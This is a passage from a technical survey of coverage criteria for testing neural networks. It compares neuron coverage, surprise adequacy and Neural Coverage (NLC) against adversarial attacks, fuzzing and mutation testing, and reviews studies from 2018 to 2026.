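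The two kinds of image also had different effects on retraining. The table gives accuracy after retraining for one network from each dataset.

| Network | Retrained on | Ordinary images | DeepHunter images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | Coverage-guided images | 98.7% | 90.3% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | PGD images | 97.6% | 91.3% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Coverage-guided images | 75.4% | 60.5% | 0.1% |
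| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | PGD images | 86.7% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | Coverage-guided images | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | PGD images | 85.8% | 71.3% | 46.6% |

Networks retrained on coverage-guided images had almost no defence against PGD attacks. Retraining on PGD images helped against PGD but reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images for all five CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. On SVHN, retraining on coverage-guided images raised accuracy on ordinary images by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, while retraining on PGD images lowered it by between 3.9 and 6.1. On CIFAR-10, retraining on coverage-guided images lowered ResNet-20's accuracy on ordinary images by 16 points, and VGG-16 did not converge, ending at 10%, the same as guessing among ten labels.

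Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient-based attacks cause more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001), this time using FGSM, which needs less computation, as well as PGD. They also confirmed that retraining on images from the attacks lowers accuracy on images from DeepHunter (p = 0.024). In their experiments, retraining on either set of images significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary images, so the gain Yan and colleagues saw on SVHN may not generalize.

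The replication did not support the earlier study's explanation for why the two methods find different failures. The earlier study suggested that they differ because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which gradient-based attacks cannot do. Yang and colleagues tested this with two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one that could only change pixel values, such as by adding noise, and one that could only move, reshape or blur the picture. If the explanation were right, retraining on gradient-based attacks should have protected the networks better against the version that changes pixel values. It did not, and the two versions also caused failures at similar rates (p = 0.45).

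They concluded that the two methods uncover different defects even when both only change pixel values. The difference may instead come from the size of the changes, since DeepHunter accepts larger ones than the attacks usually make. In either case, DeepHunter finds some failures that PGD misses, so a tester may have reason to use both. This supports using DeepHunter's transformations, but a fuzzer could apply them without measuring coverage.

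### Disagreements between the studies

| Study | Coverage compared with | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | CLEVER score and Lipschitz constant of 100 networks | NC, five *DeepGauge* criteria, two surprise measures | Weak or no correlation; no benefit from raising coverage in retraining |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of adversarial and of misclassified inputs in suites of equal size | NC, four *DeepGauge* criteria, two surprise criteria | Neuron criteria generally fail; LSC works on more than half of the networks |
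| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Attack success, naturalness, evenness of answers | NC at four thresholds | Less natural images; no consistent relation with attack success |
| Yan and colleagues | Eleven robustness measures after retraining; PGD | NC, five *DeepGauge* criteria, two surprise measures | No correlation above 0.4; PGD finds more failures on seven of eight networks |
| Yang and colleagues | The same eleven measures; PGD and FGSM | NC and five *DeepGauge* criteria | Images that raise coverage are not significantly better for retraining |

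The results for surprise seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues looked at failures in test suites and found that LSC often tracks the share of failing tests. The other two studies looked at how robust a network is. Dong and colleagues found a negative correlation between likelihood-based surprise and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, and Yan and colleagues found no correlation above 0.4. RobOT's experiments had already shown that a tool can produce more failing tests than a rival and still improve the network less.

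Two experiments conflict more directly over adversarial examples in suites of equal size. Usman and colleagues found that coverage responded to a rising share of these examples in most settings, whereas Chen and colleagues generally found no moderate correlation. Usman and colleagues rescaled their results, which can make a tiny rise look large and may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues drew hundreds of random suites, and such a rise would disappear in the variation between them. They also warned that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too simple to support general conclusions about a coverage criterion.

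The studies also disagree about how far the criteria measure the same thing. Dong and colleagues found that NC, KMNC, TKNC and the two surprise measures rise together, while NBC and SNAC form a separate pair. The correlations listed by Yan and colleagues do not fit this pattern, although they describe their results as consistent with it. The correlation is 0.79 between KMNC and NBC, −0.21 between the two surprise measures, and −0.26 between NC at a threshold of 0.1 and NC at a threshold of 0.9. Adding inputs can never lower NC on a given network, so the negative correlation between the two NC thresholds must come from differences between networks, some of which may score high at one threshold and low at the other.

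Harel-Canada and colleagues present higher NC as harmful, while Yang and colleagues found that it makes no significant difference. Yang and colleagues' result is a better guide to what coverage feedback contributes to a fuzzer, because their replication changed only which failing images the tool kept. Harel-Canada and colleagues' regularizer changed the images themselves, and most of their evidence of harm is that the changed images look less natural.

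## What neuron coverage measures, and what test adequacy requires

The experiments of 2019 to 2022 suggest that neuron coverage (NC) predicts failures poorly, but they do not fully explain why. Critics have proposed several explanations, some about what NC counts and others about how researchers evaluated it. The evidence for these explanations varies.

### Active neurons and regions of behaviour

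Suppose a network has one input, *x*, and two hidden neurons, relu(*x*) and relu(*x* − 1), where relu(*z*) is max(0, *z*). Its output is the first neuron minus the second. This function could keep a valve's setting between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). The two neurons divide the inputs into three regions, and the output is a linear function of *x* in each.

| Input | relu(*x*) | relu(*x* − 1) | Output |
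|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Off | Off | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | On | Off | *x* |
| Above 1 | On | On | 1 |

The single test *x* = 2 gives the neurons outputs of 2 and 1, so NC at a threshold of 0 is 100%. Yet the test enters only one of the three regions.

Branch coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false, whereas NC only requires each neuron to be active in at least one test. In a program that checks whether *x* exceeds 0 and then, separately, whether it exceeds 1, the test *x* = 2 makes both decisions true and scores 50% on branch coverage. Adding the test *x* = −1 completes branch coverage but still skips the region between 0 and 1, where one neuron is active and the other is inactive. Only a criterion that counts combinations, as path coverage does, requires a test there.

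One test in a region is also not enough to check the network's behavior there. Suppose training went wrong, and the network outputs half the first neuron's value and ignores the second neuron. For *x* = 2 it returns 1, which is correct, so the test passes with 100% NC, but the network is wrong for every other positive input. NC would be 100% for this test even if nobody checked the output. A linear function of *d* inputs has *d* + 1 coefficients, so a tester needs *d* + 1 well-chosen tests to determine it in one region. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so each region needs 785 tests, each with a known correct answer.

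Yan and colleagues suggest that a network's logic may lie in the distribution of the whole activation vector rather than in whether individual neurons fire. The valve network is a small example consistent with this, since its region depends on both neurons together.

Individual neurons may still carry information. *NCCR* (2025) found, as Pei and colleagues had, that images of the same class activate similar neurons, and it concluded that blindly raising NC is unreasonable. This is a good objection to a tool that alters a picture of a 7 to activate more neurons while keeping it a 7, but it doesn't apply to raising NC by adding pictures of classes that the suite lacks.

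### Saturation

Odena and Goodfellow cited a finding that 25 inputs bring NC close to 100%. It comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested ten small MNIST networks with 25 test images, adding small values to pixels that were zero. That addition may matter, because a zero pixel contributes nothing to any neuron's sum. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) repeated the finding in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* and added a more extreme one. They ran DeepXplore's public code on LeNet-1 and reached 100% NC with two of the inputs on which the models disagreed. The tool then found many more disagreements, but NC could not rise any further.

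Another of their figures seems to contradict the first finding. Ten random inputs covered only 30.5% of neurons on average across LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. Sekhon and Fleming give the threshold as 0, but 30.5% is in the range Pei and colleagues reported at 0.75, so the stated threshold may be a mistake. In any case, how quickly NC saturates depends on the threshold, the network and how the tester made the inputs.

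NC can't distinguish between suites that have reached its maximum. Sekhon and Fleming thought a longer list of goals would work better, and proposed counting triplets made up of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. For each of the three pairs in a triplet, the suite should produce all four on/off combinations. LeNet-5 has up to 651,720 triplets. On average across the three networks, ten random inputs reached 8.9% of this criterion and 550 generated inputs reached 31%, compared with an NC of 98.5%.

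The models disagreed on 483 of the 550 inputs, or 87.8%. Sekhon and Fleming took this as support for their criterion, since the share was about 11% or less for two earlier criteria. But they generated the inputs with DeepXplore's method, which pushes models towards disagreement whatever the coverage goal is, so that method could account for the high share. The low coverage from random inputs shows that the goals are hard to reach, but not that the criterion is good, because a tester could easily invent hard goals that are irrelevant to failures.

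### Adversarial examples throughout the activation space

Sekhon and Fleming called for finer criteria in a ten-minute talk at a software engineering conference in May 2019. In the next talk of the session, Li, Ma and colleagues argued that finer criteria would not help (*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, 2019). They claimed that adversarial examples lie throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while the available natural samples are very sparse. They also claimed that the fault-finding credited to high coverage more likely comes from searching for adversarial examples.

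The first claim undermines the assumption Tian and colleagues made for DeepTest that one test can represent all the inputs in the same cell of the divided space. If almost every cell contains both inputs that pass and inputs that fail, a passing test is weak evidence about the other inputs in its cell. The group repeated this point in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019).

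The argument depends on failure rates differing between cells. Suppose instead that the space has 100 cells and 1% of the inputs in each cell fail. A suite of 100 random tests will then find one failure on average, whether it takes one test from each cell or all 100 from the same cell. A gradient-based attack might find 100 failures in a single cell.

Now suppose that all the failures are in one cell, where every input fails. The suite with one test per cell is certain to find a failure, while 100 tests from one randomly chosen cell have only a 1% chance of finding any. Coverage therefore helps if failures cluster in particular cells, so Li and colleagues' argument holds only if they don't.

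The evidence on adversarial examples favours Li and colleagues, since Yan and colleagues' attacks could succeed without raising coverage. Li and colleagues' argument is weaker for a fault with one specific trigger, such as the backdoor Usman and colleagues planted, which some criteria did respond to.

Coverage criteria can also be too fine, because natural samples are sparse. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarizes the criticism that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural inputs that a network gets wrong. *DeepGauge*'s top-*k* patterns, for example, are too fine because they gave almost every ImageNet image its own cell, so covering one of those cells provides no information about any other image.

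Li and colleagues call their exploration preliminary, but their second claim has support from DeepXplore's runs without the coverage term and from Yang and colleagues' replication.

### Suite size and perturbation

Two confounds can make coverage look like a predictor of failures when it isn't. One is the size of the suite. If a random test meets goal *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected coverage of *n* independent tests is

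average over all goals of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose each test has a 0.1 probability of meeting any given coverage goal, and the network fails on 5% of inputs regardless of which goals they meet. On average, ten tests cover 65% of the goals and find 0.5 failures, while twenty tests cover 88% and find one failure. Pooling suites of both sizes would produce a spurious correlation between coverage and failures found.

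The other confound is perturbation. Unlike an ordinary image, an adversarial image has been altered, and the network gets it wrong. The alteration can shift activations whether or not it causes an error. Coverage-guided tools tend to alter images heavily. Yan and colleagues compare testing on such images to giving a program inputs that may violate its preconditions, the requirements its inputs must meet. If a program fails on an input that violates them, the program isn't necessarily faulty.

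The comparisons that researchers have made, or could make, separate these factors to different degrees:

| Comparison | What differs between the suites |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images, with and without added adversarial images | Size, perturbation and failures |
| Suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial images | Perturbation and failures |
| Suites of equal size with different shares of ordinary images that the network gets wrong | Failures, and whatever makes those images difficult |
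| Equally altered images, half of which the network gets wrong in one suite and none in the other | Mainly failures |

Random noise could provide the altered images that the network still gets right. Kim and colleagues distinguish this untargeted noise from adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead the model. If noise raised a criterion's score as much as an equally large attack did, the criterion would be measuring how much the image had changed rather than whether the network failed.

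Kim and colleagues also question the assumption that a good criterion should give adversarial images higher coverage than ordinary test images. They argue that a suite that reveals faults well may have lower coverage if it concentrates on edge cases instead of spreading across the input space. For example, a tester who has found a weakness at one kind of road junction might reasonably add fifty more images of similar junctions, which would activate hardly any new neurons.

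### What counts as a fault

Software testers distinguish a failure, which is a wrong result, from a fault, which is the mistake that causes it. An adversarial example is an input that produces a failure, so a thousand of them might all come from one underlying weakness. Even so, Kim and colleagues note that most studies of coverage for neural networks judge a criterion by its response to adversarial examples. They list several other possibilities, including inputs that cause wrong predictions, coding errors, and badly chosen hyperparameters (settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate). Each has drawbacks as a yardstick:

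| What researchers could count | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | A 7 with altered pixels that the network labels 2 | A search can produce huge numbers from one weakness |
| Natural errors | An untidy 7 that the network labels 1 | They are rare in accurate networks, and finding them requires labels |
| Mistakes in training | A learning rate that is far too high | They may make the network worse everywhere, with no particular input to find |
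| Mutants | A copy of the network trained on corrupted labels | They may not resemble real mistakes |

The choice affects which test suites seem adequate. Kim and colleagues warn that a developer who focuses only on adversarial examples may leave a network exposed to failures on difficult but ordinary inputs.

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to evaluate code coverage because the researcher knows how many there are. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that the method works for neural networks. They begin with error seeding, in which a tester plants errors and uses the share that the tests catch to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the tests catch 40 of 50 planted errors and also reveal 20 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones, there are 25 in total and 5 remain. If they are half as easy to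 catch, there are 50 and 30 remain. Goldman and Tsotsos see no way to ensure that planted errors in a network are as hard to detect as real ones, and they ask whether changing a weight is equivalent to failing to learn a feature.

That objection applies most directly to tools that alter a finished network, as some of the mutations in DeepMutation do. DeepCrime, a later tool, instead introduces mistakes into the training process, for instance by removing some of the training data or changing the learning rate, and then trains the mutant. A network trained without pictures of a certain kind has failed to learn from them, so its faults are at least the right sort. The drawback is the amount of training required. Two runs of the same code produce different networks because training involves chance, so the tester has to train several copies of the original and of each mutant to see whether they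 differ reliably.

Researchers could use such mutants to repeat Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment, comparing high-coverage and low-coverage suites of the same size. None of the five studies from 2019 to 2022 did this, so their negative results are mostly about adversarial examples, ordinary misclassifications and robustness, and provide less evidence about mistakes in training.

### Features missing from the training data

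NC can only set goals for the neurons a network has, and training determines what those neurons respond to. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a model that detects ships by the presence of water. Suppose all its training pictures showed ships at sea, and the test pictures come from the same collection. The tests will activate the neurons that respond to water, and the model will label the pictures correctly. If no neuron responds to the shape of a hull, testers will have no uncovered neuron to prompt them to add a picture of a ship in dry dock. As Goldman and Tsotsos put it, high NC may simply mean that the test set shares many of the training set's biases.

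Finer criteria have the same limitation because they subdivide the behaviour of the same neurons. An unusual input, such as a ship in dry dock, might still produce an unusual combination of activations and count as new coverage, but the tester would have to think of including it without guidance from the criterion.

More test images do not solve the problem either, if they come from the same biased source. Goldman and Tsotsos express this with a formula for the error in a network's measured accuracy:

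mean squared error = E[ρ²] · ((*N* − 1) / *n*) · (1 − *n* / *N*) · σ²

Here *N* is the number of images that the network could meet in use, *n* is the number in the test set, and σ² is the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether the test set includes an image and whether the network gets it right. If ρ² averages 0.01 and the test set contains half of all possible images, the estimate is only as good as one from 100 images chosen at random. This example is extreme, because a bound in the same paper shows that the correlation must be far smaller when the test set is a tiny fraction of all images. But the tester cannot work out ρ from the test set alone, and so has to know something about how the images were chosen.

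A claim that a network is reliable enough to use therefore depends on tests that represent its use, with a known right answer for each. Goldman and Tsotsos think this is feasible in some settings. For example, all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could approximate a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. NC contributes nothing to a claim of reliability. Their argument is weaker against using NC to look for faults, because that doesn't require a representative sample.

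### What a developer can do about an uncovered neuron

Code coverage has many of the same weaknesses. A test can run a line without checking its result, and a coverage tool cannot detect a rule that the programmer forgot to write. Developers still find coverage useful for finding untested code. If every test of the ticket program used an adult non-member, the coverage report would show that line four had never run. A developer could see from line three that a child or a member would reach it, and could look up the correct price for the new test in the price list.

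A report that neuron 87 in the third layer never fired is much less informative. It describes neither the inputs that would activate the neuron nor the right answer for them. The list of uncovered neurons also grows if the tester raises the threshold, even though the tests have not changed. A developer could still investigate in three steps:

1. Run the training set through the network. If the neuron never fires there either, no new test may be needed. With ReLU and a threshold of 0, such a neuron contributes nothing on any training input, and the developer could remove it. If many neurons are like this, training may have gone wrong.
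2. If some training images do activate the neuron, look at the ones that activate it most. If they have something recognizable in common, such as being taken at night, add labelled test images of that kind.
3. If they have nothing recognizable in common, a tool can search for an input that activates the neuron, as DeepXplore does. The result may look unnatural and have no clear right answer, in which case it may be better to leave the neuron uncovered.

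Low NC could help at the second step, much as an unexecuted branch does. *NCCR* observes that images of one class activate similar neurons, which makes this plausible. However, a developer with labels could find a missing class more easily by counting the labels. NC would be more useful for gaps that the labels don't record, such as a lack of dark or blurred pictures.

Some researchers defend other uses. Usman and colleagues believe that detailed coverage reports can help developers understand and debug networks. Yan et al. (2020), in a version revised in 2023, found that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other. (This is not the Yan who compared DeepHunter with PGD.)

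Sun and colleagues consider a network robust if its tests have high coverage and few of them are adversarial examples, since high coverage suggests that the search for failures was thorough. They compared two MNIST networks, one with 20 and 40 filters in its two convolutional layers and the other with 2 and 4. For one pair of features, sign-sign coverage was nearly the same, at 99.7% for the larger network and 100% for the smaller one, but adversarial examples made up 1.6% of the larger network's tests and 7.6% of the smaller one's. High coverage makes a low share of adversarial examples more convincing only if coverage counts the places where failures occur, and the correlation studies mostly failed to find that link.

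Those studies tested whether high coverage predicts failures or robustness. NC could have a more modest use, which is to help developers who examine uncovered neurons find gaps they would otherwise have missed, but this remains largely untested.

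## Coverage based on distributions and input features, 2018 to 2026

Neuron coverage (NC) and most of its successors divide each neuron's output into a few states and count the states that a test suite reaches. Other researchers tried to replace these states with different measures. Surprise adequacy measures how far a test is from the training data, and Neural Coverage (NLC) measures how widely a whole layer's outputs spread. Input-side criteria count kinds of input instead of using neuron outputs.

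### Surprise adequacy and surprise coverage

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argued that a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike those it learned from. They objected that counting neurons reveals little about any single input. *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC), for example, doesn't record how far an output went beyond the training range. Surprise adequacy instead scores each input by its activation trace, the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. Kim and Yoo also took part in the 2026 critique of NLC.

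The likelihood-based version (LSA) estimates how common similar traces are in the training data *D*. It places a bell-shaped curve *K* on each training trace and averages the curves, a method called kernel density estimation:

density(*x*) = (1 / |*D*|) · Σ *K*(trace(*x*) − trace(*t*)), summed over all *t* in *D*

LSA(*x*) = −log density(*x*)

With natural logarithms, a density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6 and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. For a classifier, the tool compares an input only with training inputs that have the same predicted label. Using every neuron would take too much computation, so the tool uses one layer and drops neurons whose output hardly varies.

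The distance-based version (DSA) works in three steps:

1. Find the nearest training trace with the same predicted label as the test, and measure the distance to it.
2. From that training trace, measure the distance to the nearest training trace with a different label.
3. Divide the distance from step 1 by the distance from step 2.

Suppose inputs A and B from the four-neuron example are the whole training set, the network labels A a cat and B a truck, and C is a test. The distances are 0.30 between A and C, 0.71 between B and C, and 1.01 between A and B. If the network labels C a cat, its surprise is 0.30/1.01, or 0.30. If it labels C a truck, its surprise is higher, at 0.71/1.01, or 0.71, because C's activations are closer to A's than to B's. DSA needs class labels, so it does not suit networks that predict a steering angle.

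These scores apply to single inputs. To turn them into surprise coverage, the tester chooses an upper bound *U*, divides the range from 0 to *U* into *n* equal buckets, and counts the buckets that the suite reaches:

SC(*T*) = (buckets that contain the score of at least one test in *T*) / *n*

With *U* = 2 and ten buckets, a suite of two tests with scores of 0.30 and 0.71 covers the second and fourth buckets, giving 20% coverage. If the tester fixes *U* in advance, surprise coverage is monotonic and order-independent, and it has a known maximum.

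An input can be arbitrarily surprising, so setting the bound means judging which inputs are still relevant to the network's task. A traffic sign, for example, is of little use for testing an animal classifier. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the bound by hand for each network. For the likelihood version, the bound ranged from 5 for the steering model Chauffeur to 2,000 for their MNIST network. They used 1,000 buckets, and since each test falls into at most one, a suite of 100 tests could cover no more than 10%.

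Bucketing also discards most of the information in the trace. A blurred 7 and a 4 with an odd loop fall into the same bucket if they are equally surprising, so including both in a suite adds no more coverage than including one, even if they expose different weaknesses.

### What surprise responds to

Surprise has some connection with natural errors. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that networks were less accurate on the more surprising images in the ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. This result did not involve adversarial attacks, so it avoids the main weakness of most evidence for neuron criteria.

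Most of their other evidence concerns adversarial examples. They trained a simple classifier to detect adversarial examples using surprise values, and measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. With DSA computed over all neurons, the AUC was at least 97% on MNIST for each of five attacks, and between 72% and 93% on CIFAR-10.

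The choice of layer could reverse the result. For the same MNIST network and Carlini–Wagner attack, LSA gave an AUC of 99.5% in the first layer but 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples tended to be less surprising than ordinary test images.

Randomness in training is another source of variation. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained 100 copies of one MNIST network that differed only in this randomness, then tested how well surprise separated ordinary images from altered ones.

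| Altered images | Average AUC, DSA | Average AUC, LSA | Range across copies, LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76–0.80 |

Surprise was weaker at recognizing realistic corruptions, which are closer to the inputs a network receives in use. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several trained copies of a network, because a result from one copy may not hold for another. They measured detection of altered images, rather than coverage or failures, and used only MNIST.

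They also sped up DSA, which compares every test with every training input. The original code took almost five minutes for the 10,000 MNIST test images on a laptop, and the faster implementation took 13 seconds. Using only a third of the training data lowered DSA's ability to detect adversarial images by less than 1%.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo also tested whether surprise can guide retraining. They drew 100 altered images from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lower half, the lower three quarters or the full range, and trained the network on them for five more passes. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations. Their headline example is an MNIST network whose accuracy on FGSM images was 15.6% with the narrowest range and 28.7% with the full one. (They call this a 77.5% improvement, but the two figures make it 84%.)

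They took this as support for covering a wide range of surprise. But the wider ranges also included images that were more surprising, and no set was drawn only from the top quarter. So the benefit may have come from adding very surprising images, whether or not the set also included familiar ones.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, later tested whether surprise coverage responds to failures or merely to altered images. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and added adversarial perturbations that did not change the network's answers. They counted how many DSA buckets these images reached that the training data had not, and compared the count with that for the full, unaltered test set of 10,000 images.

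| Network | Unaltered test set | 1,000 images altered with PGD | 1,000 images altered with Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 146 | 463 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 253 | 1,295 | 52 |
| MobileNetV2 | 148 | 427 | 0 |

With PGD, a tenth as many images reached three to five times as many new buckets, although the alterations had caused no new errors. Earlier studies lacked this kind of control. It shows that distance-based surprise coverage can rise sharply from perturbation alone. The same effect might explain part of Chen and colleagues' positive results for likelihood-based surprise coverage, which this control did not include.

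### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion, NLC, in the same 2023 conference paper. They treat the layer, rather than the neuron, as the smallest unit of computation because the neurons in a layer process features jointly.

NLC is designed to meet eight requirements. A criterion should describe neuron outputs as continuous values, capture correlations between neurons, reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed, and respond to how densely they cluster. It should also be able to use the training data, run as matrix operations on modern hardware, update with little computation when a new test arrives, and need no settings from the user. Its designers judge NLC to be the only criterion that meets all eight. The requirements do not include monotonicity, order independence or a known maximum.

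For one neuron, NLC is the variance of its output over the test suite. For a layer, it also uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if the two tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if there is no linear relation. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons *m*, and sums over the layers:

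NLC = Σ over layers of (1 / *m*²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

Here cov(*i*, *i*) is the variance of neuron *i*. In the four-neuron example, inputs A and B together give an NLC of 0.040. Adding C lowers it to 0.028, because C's outputs lie between those of A and B. Yuan and colleagues recognized that variance can fall this way, so their tool updates the value only when a new test raises it.

They evaluated NLC on test suites that they thought had a clear order of diversity. For one comparison, they added random noise to 100 test images until they had as many images as the original test set. They then made a noisy suite ten times that size, also from 100 images. They argued that the original set was the most diverse and the smaller noisy set the least. The table shows how much each suite increased coverage beyond that of the training data for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

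| Suite | NLC | KMNC (*k* = 100) | Top-*k* neuron coverage (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 1.03 | 8.5% | 0.38% |
| Noisy copies, ten times as many | 0.47 | 28.4% | 0.68% |
| Noisy copies, equal number | 0.05 | 27.0% | 0.36% |

NLC ranked the test suites in the expected order on all three image classifiers, with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on a text classifier. Most other criteria usually scored the largest suite highest, which fits the earlier evidence that they respond to suite size.

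In a second comparison, NLC was higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary tests, and lower for 1,000 perturbed images that the network still classified as before. On ResNet50, NLC was 22.9 for PGD examples, 1.0 for the test set and 0.2 for the perturbed images. Yuan and colleagues concluded that NLC responds to failures rather than to perturbation. But they made the adversarial examples from the 50,000 training images, with a success rate above 98%, so that set was about fifty times as large as the set of 1,000 perturbed images. A better test would have compared equal numbers of failing and non-failing images with equally large perturbations.

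The fuzzing results are more convincing. Each fuzzer started from 1,000 seed images and mutated an image up to 50 times, looking for a version that raised coverage without changing too much. It kept that version as a new seed. The table shows how many of the images kept by each fuzzer ResNet50 got wrong.

| Guide | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| NC | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
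| Top-*k* neuron patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The unguided run also mutated its own mutants further, so it is a better baseline than most papers on neural-network fuzzers offered. Unlike the other runs, it did not check whether an image had changed too much, which makes NLC's lead harder to attribute to heavier distortion. Two standard measures of image quality also favoured NLC's images. On ImageNet, NLC's failures involved 732 classes, compared with 595 for the unguided run.

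### The 2026 critique of NLC

Kim and colleagues call the fuzzing experiment properly designed and accept that NLC can be useful for guiding a test generator, but they dispute that it is a coverage criterion. In their example, adding two tests to a suite lowers its score on NLC, which is based on variance, from 100 to 62.5.

In the same example, updating only on increases made the result depend on the order of the tests. To see whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times. The lowest value was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. A developer might easily mistake a difference this large for a real improvement in a test suite.

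NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to measure what share of the goals a suite has met. Yuan and colleagues defended this choice in their original paper, arguing that reaching 100% on a neuron criterion does not mean that the tests have revealed all of a network's behaviour. They noted that CIFAR-10's training data alone gave ResNet full NC at a threshold of 0.2. Their objection to NC is sound, but their advice to raise NLC as far as possible does not give developers a stopping point.

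The critique next questions the sum of absolute values. Take two covariance matrices for three neurons, each of which has a variance of 4:

| | Covariance of 1 and 2 | Covariance of 2 and 3 | Covariance of 1 and 3 | Sum of absolute entries | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| Single link | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 48 |

NLC is the same for both, even though the neurons are related in different ways. The sum also counts every covariance twice, because the matrix lists each pair of neurons in both orders.

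More seriously, NLC can give a higher score to a suite that covers fewer combinations of outputs. Suppose two tests give a pair of neurons the outputs (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Both variances and the covariance are 4, so NLC is 16/4, or 4. Adding tests with outputs (2, −2) and (−2, 2) covers all four combinations of signs, but it reduces the covariance to zero and NLC to 2. A tool that updates only when NLC increases would ignore both new tests.

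Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the outputs spread over. In this example, the determinant rises from 0 to 16 when the suite gains the two missing combinations. They acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and would not solve NLC's basic problems with monotonicity, order and the lack of a maximum.

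The determinant is also zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, however varied the tests are. This is because the outputs of *n* tests, measured from their average, can vary in at most *n* − 1 independent directions. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore needs at least 1,001 tests before the determinant can distinguish one suite from another. A single neuron that never varies, such as neuron 3 in the four-neuron example, also makes the determinant zero for any number of tests. A usable version would first have to reduce each layer to a few directions, and choosing how many would reintroduce the kind of setting that NLC was meant to avoid.

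Adding up the layers causes a further problem because some layers produce much larger numbers than others. On every network and dataset in the critique, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. NLC was meant to combine information from all layers, though this imbalance might be acceptable to a tester who cares mainly about the last one. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as code coverage tools do for files and functions. Two suites may then be impossible to rank, since each could do better on a different layer.

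### Comparing suites without assuming which is better

Kim and colleagues also object that the expected orders in NLC's evaluation were assumptions. They offer counterexamples, which are weaker than their mathematical objections.

One experiment tested whether noisy copies of a small set of images make a less diverse test suite. The researchers grouped the CIFAR-10 test images into 100 clusters by activation and made noisy copies of the most central image in each. They then compared the distribution of neuron activations for these copies with that for the full test set, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. The difference was 0.00008, compared with 0.011 for copies of 100 images from a single cluster. Copies of 100 random images came even closer, at 0.00006. The researchers concluded that a suite of noisy copies is not necessarily less diverse. But the measure compares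 averaged distributions, so a small set can match the average while missing the rare inputs that testers want.

The other counterexample uses 101 mutants made with DeepCrime, which introduces mistakes into training. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that the ordinary test set was stronger than perturbed images that leave the network's answers unchanged. In the critique, the perturbed images killed 46 mutants and the ordinary ones killed 44. That margin is small, and the comparison seems to have used a perturbed copy of the whole test set, whereas the original assumption concerned 1,000 perturbed images and rested partly on the test set being ten times larger. Still, the result shows that perturbed images can be useful tests even when the original network classifies them correctly. According to Kim and colleagues, the perturbations push images closer to the boundary between two labels, where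 a changed network is more likely to give a different answer.

They advise researchers to use nested suites, in which each suite contains all the tests of the previous one. The larger suite detects every fault that the smaller one does, so researchers know it is at least as strong. They can then measure how strongly a criterion responds as the suites improve, if the criterion is itself monotonic.

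Nested suites do not remove the effect of size, however, because any added test may raise coverage whether or not it finds a new fault. Researchers could control for size by extending the same suite in two ways, once with tests that kill new mutants and once with an equal number of tests that kill no new ones. Coverage under a useful criterion should rise more in the first case. Kim and colleagues would prefer real faults to mutants but note that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of such faults.

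### Counting kinds of input

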